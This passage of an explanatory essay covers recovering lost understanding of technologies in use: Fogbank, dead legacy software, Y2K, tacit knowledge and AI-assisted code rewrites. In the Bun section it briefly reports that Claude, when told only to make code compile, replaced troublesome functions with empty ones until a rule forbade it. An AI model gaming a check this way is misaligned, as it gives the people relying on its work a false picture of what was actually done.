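# Regaining understanding of a technology after it is in wide use: historical cases and what they imply for AI

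## What it means to lose understanding of a technology in use

Societies often depend on technologies that nobody fully understands. The people who understood a machine may have retired without passing on what they knew, or nobody may ever have worked out why a treatment works. Large AI models raise the same problem. Their developers know how to train them but can explain only part of how they arrive at an answer, while businesses and governments rely on them for more and more work. If people stop understanding the AI systems they rely on, can they regain that understanding?

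Engineers, doctors, regulators and accident investigators have faced versions of this question before. They have tried to remake a nuclear warhead material after its makers had left, to read software whose programmers had left, and to make anaesthetics safe without knowing how they work. They have reviewed medicines and chemicals long after they went on sale, re-examined the credit models behind the 2008 financial crisis, and used records to reconstruct a stock market crash and two major blackouts. Recovery here means either regaining an understanding that people once had or understanding a technology for the first time after it is in use.

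### Two kinds of understanding

Understanding a technology can be operational or mechanistic. Operational understanding is knowing how to use a technology safely and spot trouble, with or without knowing why it works. Mechanistic understanding is knowing how the parts produce the behaviour, well enough to predict what a change would do. Most adults have operational understanding of a bicycle, since they can ride one, notice that the chain is loose and find out how to fix it. Few riders could say how the bicycle would balance if the front wheel were moved forward by five centimetres, and builders may not do much better. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) notes that bicycle design has advanced largely by trial and error, and that neither designers nor riders can explain its principles in depth.

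The test of predicting a change matters because people can reach right answers without being able to predict what a change would do. In the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. As Shiffrin and colleagues retell the story, Newton calculated the correct answer but gave a faulty explanation that would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. Mechanistic understanding also comes in degrees. Physicists have long had equations for airflow, but aircraft manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels rather than rely on the equations alone.

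People are bad at noticing which kind of understanding they have. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reports an experiment in which 329 students rated, from one to seven, how well they understood 41 devices such as a stapler, a car and a desk fan. Half the students saw a picture of each whole device, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed. The first group gave an average rating of 5.37 and the second 4.22, and the first group's ratings were higher for 40 of the 41 devices. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so the first group presumably knew no more than the second. Most likely, seeing the parts made students consider how the devices work, which they had not been doing. Nobody has run this experiment on a bank or a hospital, but staff who operate a system every day without trouble might sincerely report that they understand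 it, even if they don't know how it works.

For most of history, people had little more than an operational understanding of their technologies. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the economic historian Joel Mokyr's work, describes inventors before the Industrial Revolution as people who knew that something worked but not why. They could use what they had, but their attempts to improve it were haphazard. Not knowing the mechanism also made good practices hard to defend. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis saw that far fewer mothers died when medical staff washed their hands, but he could not show that handwashing killed dangerous bacteria. His colleagues might have listened sooner if he had been able to.

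### Three ways to lack it

Sometimes people understood a technology and later lost that understanding. American weapons plants once made Fogbank, a material in some nuclear warheads, and later had to learn to make it again. Old business and government software is a more common example. The programs still run, but the programmers who knew why they run that way have retired. People trying to recover this kind of understanding at least know that it is possible, because somebody once understood enough to make the technology work.

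In other cases, nobody ever understood the technology. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the nineteenth century without a settled explanation of how they work. Companies sold many medicines and industrial chemicals for years before anyone gathered good evidence on whether the medicines worked or the chemicals were safe. Large AI models mostly belong in this group, because training, rather than a designer, sets their internal workings. There is no earlier expert to consult, and an explanation simple enough to be useful may not exist.

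Sometimes the understanding exists in pieces that nobody has put together. When American share prices plunged and rebounded in one afternoon in 2010, each exchange and trading firm had records of its own part. Grid operators and power companies were in a similar position after the blackouts of 2003 and 2025. In such cases, regaining understanding depends as much on whether someone can compel the others to hand over their records as on scientific skill. The credit models used before 2008 fit this pattern only partly, because some of the missing knowledge was scattered among lenders, banks and rating agencies, but some of it nobody had.

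Scattered knowledge also raises moral problems. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that no one is clearly responsible for it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that the knowledge needed to act well may also be more than any one person can obtain. If so, putting someone in charge will not help much until someone has also brought that knowledge together.

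### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

An organisation can lose knowledge while keeping all its documents, largely because documents do not capture tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pass on by working together. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge in *The TEA Set* by following one device, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, which ran at a much higher gas pressure than earlier gas lasers. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment was modest, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

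In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. The first attempt after a visit often failed, and they had to go back. People told him of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

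Part of the trouble was that the successful laboratories did not understand their own device. One builder had four contradictory theories of how it worked. One laser's success turned out to depend on an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the laboratory with the working laser supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible. A second filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

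Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later called the transformer kind of problem "unrecognised knowledge". An experimenter does something a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. His example here was measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. Physicists in Moscow had reported extraordinarily high values, which Western laboratories could not match for about twenty years. A group in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and hosting a Russian colleague twice. Collins attributes only some of the delay to tacit knowledge, since Western scientists also doubted the Russian results and wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

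The laser study also has limits. Collins admits that he picked a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and experimental and little of the skill had yet become part of ordinary training. The laboratories were competing, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so part of what looks like tacit knowledge was secrecy. He also allows that a laboratory might reinvent the device without help, since one British and one French group were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. When there is no expert left to visit, reinvention is the only option, and scholars disagree about how hard it would be for nuclear weapons.

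### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use answers that work without knowing why they work. This differs from tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot write down, because here people have no explanation to write down. He takes the idea from drug discovery, where companies have long tested substances on animals and then on people, sold the ones that helped, and left the explanation for later. Aspirin dates from 1897, and Zittrain puts the explanation of how it works in 1995, so patients took it for 98 years without one.

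Zittrain accepts the use of some things that nobody can explain, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for that reason. But he worries about what happens as such cases accumulate. Without a theory of how a system works, users cannot tell how it will behave in unusual conditions. For example, students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph in ways no person would notice, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with very high confidence.

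Debts can also build up between systems. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an unremarkable second-hand book about fly genetics on sale for more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival was setting its own at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. Each rule was sensible on its own and not hard to understand, but nobody was responsible for the combination. Drugs have a similar problem, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of drugs, and doctors tend to discover the harmful ones only after the drugs are on the market.

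The debt metaphor is imperfect because a borrower knows the sum and the due date, whereas nobody using aspirin in 1950 could have said when an explanation would come, how much work it would take, or whether its absence would ever do harm. Zittrain's proposed remedy would partly address this. He suggests keeping a balance sheet of where people rely on unexplained answers, and holding the data and algorithms behind the widely used ones in escrow so that researchers can look for the theory later. He also worries that this research may never happen, since a company satisfied with answers has little reason to look for theory, and researchers who want to may have no access.

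### The Collingridge dilemma

Leaving the explanation of a technology for later is safe only if people can still act on it when it comes. The British scholar David Collingridge doubted that they could in a 1980 book. He argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this happens because people and institutions arrange their lives and work around the technology, and because groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

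Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes in applying it to AI. He wanted people to make decisions that would do limited harm if they proved wrong. Genus and Stirling list several measures from his work, including keeping several technical options alive and preferring those with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown. For instance, it is easier to change plans with many small power stations than with a few huge ones, though some economies of scale are lost. Such measures work best early. For technologies already entrenched, Collingridge called for continued monitoring and public argument, but he did not say how to decide who should take part.

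Collingridge's dilemma separates knowing from being able to act, so an investigation can fully recover understanding of a technology and still change nothing. The dilemma also assumes that people learn more about a technology the longer they use it, which is not always true. Where experts retire and nobody replaces them, knowledge shrinks while dependence grows, which is worse than the situation Collingridge described. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* objects that he identified a timing problem without explaining its cause. Histories of particular technologies can supply some of that explanation.

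### The limits of arguing from cases

A historical case can show that a recovery was possible and what it took, but it gives little evidence of how likely recovery is. An agency that solves a mystery is more likely to publish a report than one that replaces a system it could not decipher. In the TEA laser study, for example, one British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. The group had entered the field too late to be among the seven laboratories that Collins studied, and his paper covers its failure in three sentences. Any collection of well-documented recoveries will therefore lean towards success, and seven cases would be too few to yield a probability even without that bias.

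AI may not resemble the older technology in the ways that matter. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers in this area concede that history can't show what would have happened otherwise, that a single case is a small sample, and that the surviving record may be biased. They also note that AI is software and spreads easily, that it changes faster, that private companies lead its development, and that no event has produced the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz adds that AI is moving so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the last one.

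Hatz still thinks the comparison is worth making, because much of its value does not depend on the cases being alike. Many writers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They found that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and some concluded that governments would do better to control the supply of advanced computer chips. Comparisons with blackouts or anaesthetics can also be informative where they fail. Engineers reconstructing a blackout can check their account against the physics of power lines, which has been well understood for over a century, but researchers studying the inside of a large AI model have nothing comparable to check theirs against.

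## Relearning how to make Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. The government keeps its composition and production process secret, but has published much about its trouble making Fogbank again. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made the material for the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and finished the last of those warheads in 1989. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production for good and dismantle the Fogbank facility. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the W76, which needed new Fogbank. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left.

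### Keeping old warheads without testing them

When the government closed the facility, it had no plans to refurbish the W76. During the Cold War the United States replaced its older warheads with new designs, which it tested by exploding them underground. It stopped underground testing in 1992, and Congress then told the Department of Energy to maintain the existing weapons without it. Under the resulting programme, called stockpile stewardship, staff take sample warheads apart to look for signs of ageing, test parts and materials in experiments that involve no nuclear explosion, and use computer simulations to estimate whether the warheads would still work. In 1996 the department added a programme to replace ageing parts so that warheads would last another 20 to 30 years.

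This policy made old materials harder to give up, as *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) explains in a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, considered a cheaper substitute for Fogbank that would be easier to make. But simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory were not good enough to show that the substitute would behave in exactly the same way, and the NNSA could no longer test it in a nuclear explosion. The navy wanted Fogbank because of its record in past nuclear tests.

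The NNSA dropped the substitute, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. But the agency had already listed lessons from refurbishing another warhead, the W87, and one was not to assume that it could repeat a past success.

### Eight years to a usable product

The NNSA recognised the risk. It had kept few records of the process and had lost nearly all its experts, so it planned to open a new facility at Y-12 two years before it needed finished warheads, to leave time to relearn the process. In the meantime, staff would practise on a small pilot plant, the only part of the old Fogbank operation still standing.

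The new facility, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, was supposed to open in March 2005, and the schedule left no room for delay. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. It also disagreed with the NNSA over how to apply the safety rules. At a late stage the agency insisted on stricter rules, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because the construction project reported to a different office. The facility opened about a year late, leaving half the planned time to relearn the process.

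Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads. The agency paid for more work there in 2004, once it expected the new facility to be late. Staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality and adjusted the process, but they did less of this work than the NNSA had planned.

In March 2007, six months before the deadline for the first refurbished warhead, the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. It also returned to the idea of a substitute, which improved simulations had made easier to assess. The NNSA began producing good Fogbank in the spring of 2008. That August, Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) relayed news that Y-12 had completed its first set of refurbished parts. The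 first refurbished warhead followed in September, a year late.

GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million on fixing the production problems and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. Some accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* may have added to the confusion, since it describes "an additional $69 million" as spent after Code Blue had failed. The $69 million understates what relearning cost, because it leaves out the money that the NNSA had already budgeted for the new facility and the pilot plant.

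### The impurity

Los Alamos explained what had gone wrong in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a short article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and run it in the modern facility, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Fogbank they made was purer than the original, but it was unusable because the material needed one of the missing impurities.

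The old purification method had left some of this impurity behind, which slightly changed the material's structure. A later step depended on that change, but nobody had documented the effect, tested for it or controlled it. Modern purification removed more of the impurity and made the product worse. The new team's failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted, which gave the team a clue. Once they understood what the impurity did, they worked out how much Fogbank needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

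The original makers did not fully understand their own process. They had the operational understanding to make good Fogbank as long as they kept purifying the same way, but lacked the mechanistic understanding to predict what better purification would do. Maintainers of old software have the same problem when a program relies on a quirk that its authors, who have since left, never noticed.

For this reason, bringing back retired staff might have helped less than expected. A veteran could have described the old purification method but could not have warned anyone to leave the impurity in. Harry Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge, and he found another example in a laser whose transformer turned out to matter. The laser builders could visit a laboratory with a working laser and copy every detail, including those nobody thought important. Y-12 had no working production line to copy, and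 its staff had modernised the critical purification step.

The title of the Los Alamos article is therefore only partly right. The NNSA had lost skilled people, and with them much practical knowledge, but solving the problem required a fact that nobody had known before. By 2008 the new team understood this part of the process better than the people who invented it.

Outsiders still cannot easily judge how good the new Fogbank is. The NNSA maintains that it is "as good as, if not better than, the original product" because it meets its design requirements. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the people who wrote the original requirements did not know that the impurity was necessary. However, the agency kept up production for years and delivered the last of the refurbished W76s in 2018. Production depended on a single facility, which shut for months after a chemical spill in December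 2014. More than three weeks into the shutdown, Jacobson (2015) reported in *At Oak Ridge* that a federal spokesman would give no date for reopening.

### Forgotten knowledge or bad management

Fogbank soon became part of the debate over whether the United States needed new warheads. In May 2009 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the delay seemed to confirm old fears that expertise was disappearing as Cold War scientists retired. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, people had used Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old warheads would fail in the long run and that the country should design replacements. The group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, took the Los Alamos article as evidence for the opposite view, since the laboratories had restarted production once they made it a priority.

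The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which also opposed new warheads, blamed management, arguing in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) that GAO had found poor planning rather than a lack of expertise. GAO did concentrate on planning. It found that the one-year delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead, and that the NNSA might have avoided the delay if it had followed its own plan. But GAO also stated that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank.

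The NNSA denied this in a list of questions and answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to produce the material, and had met the usual difficulties of starting a complicated production process from scratch. It acknowledged that retirements had made the work harder. The denial is defensible if "recipe" means the written procedure, part of which survived. But when staff followed what they could reconstruct of it, the result was unusable, so the recipe was missing something essential. The agency also had a reason to sound reassuring, since it was answering critics who doubted that it could look after the stockpile.

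Both explanations seem right. The NNSA had to do research to make a material it had made before because staff had left, records were thin and an impurity had gone unnoticed, and poor management left little time for that research. If the facility had opened on schedule, staff would probably have seen bad batches earlier and might have found the cause before the deadline, but they would still have had to do the research.

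Recovering a lost material is not always necessary. The same audit covers the B61 bomb, which needed a plastic that the NNSA no longer made. The agency planned to reuse the old plastic, but tests showed that it did not work properly under certain conditions. Developing an alternative added $11 million to the cost, and the agency could not get that to work either. In March 2006, the military finally dropped the requirement behind the tests. The requirement dated from the 1960s and covered conditions in which the armed forces no longer used the bomb, but nobody had reviewed it before the work began. The NNSA then used old plastic from bombs that it was dismantling. Without those spare bombs, it would have had to relearn how to make the plastic.

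### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

Before anyone tried to make Fogbank again, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the ability to make whole nuclear weapons could also be lost. They disputed the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. Designing the weapons also takes tacit knowledge, they argued, which would be lost if designers stopped working and died without training successors. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then face a task closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

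Mackenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the design work there would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, also describes other countries' attempts to copy the bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

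The Soviet case is less persuasive than it looks, because the Soviet Union, devastated by war, also had to build a plutonium industry, which would have taken years however much its designers knew. The two sociologists' interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. The designers they interviewed were emphatic that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

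In *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book that includes a version of the article, MacKenzie gives reasons not to take the argument too far. People trying to build nuclear weapons again would already know roughly how hard the task was. They could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and there might be simpler routes to a crude weapon. He still considers an "accidental uninvention" quite plausible. If testing stopped, much tacit knowledge could disappear even without a decision to disarm, because designers used tests to check their judgement. They would have to rely more on simulation, and many of them were uneasy about that.

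Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied in 2007 that people in many specialities hold this kind of knowledge, and that it changes over time rather than vanishing. If he is right, the retirement of a few dozen designers is less dangerous than it seems, because chemists, engineers and computing specialists would still have much of the knowledge a new effort needed, including some that the retired designers lacked.

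Fogbank supports parts of both arguments. MacKenzie imagined a gap of perhaps two generations, but after only eleven years without production, the NNSA had almost nobody who had done the work, and copying from the records failed. MacKenzie also warned that when people revive a lost skill, it is hard to know whether they have recovered the old one or created a new one. The skill at Y-12 is partly new, because staff now deliberately add an impurity that their predecessors had unknowingly left in.

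But the recovery did not depend on the original experts. The NNSA credits people from across the weapons laboratories and plants and from commercial companies, much as one would expect from Sims's account. During the years when the ability to make Fogbank had lapsed, stewardship improved the laboratories' ability to calculate how materials would behave. In 2000 Los Alamos could not establish whether a substitute would work, but by 2007 better simulations allowed more confidence in the answer.

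Fogbank is a single material, so it is a limited test of an argument about whole weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, asks what would make disarmament hard to reverse. He argues that a country would have to take apart the whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and that letting tacit knowledge fade is only one part of this. By that standard, the United States had lost very little when the NNSA needed Fogbank, because the agency still had laboratories, money, a pilot plant and a customer who insisted on the product.

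### What the laboratories now keep

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes six digitising laboratories at its classified library, the National Security Research Center, which preserve material going back to the start of the nuclear programme. Staff at Rocky Flats, a now-closed plant in Colorado that made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports in its magazine that this documentation now helps people make better-informed decisions. Even with a good archive, people have to learn some skills by hand. In the same issue, a staff writer learns one of them, working in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves.

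The NNSA will likely need to relearn how to make other warhead materials. In March 2020, Allison Bawden, a GAO director, reminded Congress of the Fogbank delay and said that future warheads would require newly made explosives, including some that the NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. The NNSA was already working to rebuild its ability to make them.

Detailed records like those from Rocky Flats would have spared the Fogbank team some work, but the team could not have learned from any archive what the impurity did, because nobody knew. Still, if the original staff had routinely measured and recorded the contents of their purified ingredients, their successors might have found what was missing by comparing the old figures with their own. Such records are tedious to keep, and the people keeping them cannot know which measurements will matter.

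## Old software whose authors have gone

*Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, argues that programmers mainly produce a theory, held in their heads, of how the program deals with some part of the world. Old software should be easier to recover than Fogbank, because a working program records exactly what the computer will do, but that record leaves out the theory, which Naur thought mattered most. If the programmers leave, the code keeps running, but nobody knows how to change it well.

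### Living and dead programs

Naur borrowed his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a task and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code takes the form it does, and how best to fit in a change that nobody planned for. Such a programmer has mechanistic understanding and also knows what the program is for.

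Peter Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. One team had built a good compiler, and a second team wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second team received the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored features the compiler already had and the documents described at length. These additions would have destroyed the simplicity that made the design powerful. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the second team's compiler without the original team's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible in the code, but later additions had made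 it useless.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program can go on producing useful results, and people notice the loss only when someone asks for a change. Naur wrote that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". New programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory. Collins found much the same with laboratories building TEA lasers.

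Naur's claim is less absolute than it sounds. He defined a theory as something that no document can fully express, so by definition documents cannot restore one. He also conceded that new programmers would nearly always know something of the old team's theory, and that they could then revive it, though this would be costly and the revived theory might not quite fit the code. He thought it better to discard the code and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more. The practical question is whether people who never met the original programmers can change a program safely, and Naur's evidence on that was a few experiences of his own and of people he knew.

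### Repairing dates before the year 2000

The year 2000 date problem, or Y2K, forced organizations to re-examine old software on a very large scale. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, computers commonly stored years as two digits (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*), so many would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960, for example, would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. The fault was easy to explain but hard to find, because dates appeared throughout programs that people had been writing and altering for decades.

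GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a 1997 guide, told federal agencies to begin by listing the systems their work depended on. Agencies then decided which repairs to make first and which less important ones could wait. Next, programmers either expanded years to four digits or used a quicker patch, such as telling the program to treat low numbers as years after 2000. Staff tested each program alone, then with the programs it exchanged data with, and finally through a whole process from start to finish. Agencies also made plans in case the repairs failed, such as doing the work by hand.

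The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government would spend more than $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per citizen, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). The Los Angeles Times put the total at $114 billion, more than half of it spent in 1998 and 1999. The federal government started slowly. In May 1997 only 21% of the critical systems at 24 major departments and agencies were ready, but by December 1999 the figure was 99.9%, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

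Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. A ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites failed, and the Defense Department took until 3 January to restore it fully. Airport equipment that warns of dangerous winds stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and an official traced most of them to healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems.

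People disagreed about why so little had gone wrong. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's effort, argued in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the problem had been serious and the repairs had worked. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also judged the spending necessary, but its members were surprised that countries that seemed less prepared had so little trouble. *When does the new millennium begin?* reported soon after the date change that sceptics found this suspicious.

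The Senate committee offered several explanations. Countries that started late could copy methods that others had worked out, and many organisations set their clocks back. Outsiders had also known little about how much other countries relied on computers. Officials had greatly overestimated how many of the chips built into machinery would fail. In 1998 they expected 2–3% to fail, but tests in late 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. The Medicare claims show that the fault was real where nobody had repaired it. But nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was necessary, because no comparable country left its systems unrepaired.

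While making the Y2K repairs, organisations learned which systems they had, how those systems depended on one another and where they used dates. GAO listed complete inventories among the practices behind the government's success and urged agencies to maintain them. But a programmer could correct a date in a tax program without learning why the rest of it worked as it did. Y2K was an easier test than the one Naur had in mind because everybody knew the fault in advance, similar repairs worked in many programs, and staff could check a repair by setting a test computer's clock forward. Under those conditions, people who lack a program's theory can change it safely, but they might still be unable to adapt it to the next change in tax law.

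### What governments still run

Many of the old systems are still in use. For its July 2025 audit, *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 federal agencies to name the three systems they each most needed to modernise, and they named 69 in total. The auditors picked out the 11 in the worst condition, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two systems, aged 59 and 51, are written partly in COBOL, a business programming language that fewer and fewer people know. Agencies have had trouble hiring people who know it, and sometimes pay extra for them.

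Replacement has been slow. In 2019 GAO listed ten systems in urgent need of modernisation, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. Of the 11 systems in the newer audit, two had no modernisation plan and six had incomplete ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records system over worries about planning, cost and delay. It began a fourth in 2017, paused it in 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians, and later resumed it. That record counts against Naur's expectation that starting afresh would cost no more than revival. A new team also has to work out what the old system did for its users, and much of that may be written down only in the code.

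GAO also found that nobody knows how much old technology the federal government has, partly because agencies define it differently. Twenty-five years earlier, GAO had praised agencies for their complete inventories. Agencies had less reason to maintain the knowledge they gained for Y2K once the deadline passed. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make agencies list every old system they use, according to CGI (2026), a contractor that sells modernisation services.

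### Rewriting programs with AI

Rewriting a large program became much cheaper in 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, in a language called Zig. Bun had crashes and memory leaks, many of them caused by mistakes that another language, Rust, catches automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating all 535,496 lines in 11 days with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a stake in this account. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was already running on the Rust version.

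Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before moving on to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once. They then fixed some 16,000 compilation errors and kept correcting the code until it passed Bun's existing tests.

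Those tests made the project possible. They were written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they worked equally well on both versions, and they contained more than a million checks. Sumner did not delete or skip any of them. AI suits this kind of work because it can make thousands of attempts and find out automatically whether each one succeeded, without a person reading all the code. But the check has to test for the right thing. When the goal was only to make the code compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to add a rule against this.

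Speed also removes a long-standing reason that rewrites fail. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that developers keep adding features to the old program while others rewrite it, so a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years. The old program hardly has time to change during a rewrite that takes 11 days.

Hobbyists have used AI for something closer to recovery. Video games normally reach players as machine instructions, without the source code. Volunteers reverse-engineer a game by reconstructing source code that produces the same instructions, which used to take teams years. The task suits AI agents because software can check each attempt almost perfectly by comparing it with the original game. This check requires no help from the original authors and no tests that they left behind.

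### What a matching program leaves out

None of these projects shows that AI can restore a lost theory. Bun was alive in Naur's sense, because the people who had built it were still in charge. Sumner kept the translation close to the original so that anyone who understood the Zig code would also understand the Rust. The team kept its understanding of the program and did not have to recover any.

Even with the authors present and a million checks, 19 known faults got through, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always runs a line that checks an assumption, while Rust's nearest equivalent leaves such lines out of the finished program. One such line in Bun also updated a list of files, so the finished Rust program lost the update. Like the impurity in Fogbank, the update was a necessary effect of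 a step that seemed to be for something else. Tests catch such a loss only if someone thought to test for the effect.

The new owners of an old game can reproduce exactly what it does without knowing why the designers chose a certain number, or whether an odd rule is a mistake that players came to rely on. This matters little if they only want to run the game on a new machine, but a tax agency needs this kind of knowledge about its software to change one rule without breaking others.

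Readable source code is still a much better starting point than machine instructions. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics replies to Naur that a program passes on part of its theory, because code contains traces of the thinking behind it. codepoetics argues that AI models are extremely good at following these traces, but that they lack a theory of the whole program and tend to extend programs in odd ways. If so, AI could help a new team recover part of an old program's theory, and people would have to supply the rest from their knowledge of the work the program does.

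People may also lose chances to learn. Volunteers who spend years reconstructing one game's source code presumably learn a lot about how the game works. If an AI agent produces the same code for them in a few days, they may learn little about it.

### How well developers understand code written with AI

Experiments have begun to measure this loss among working programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers, who regularly programmed in Python but had never used a Python library called Trio. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

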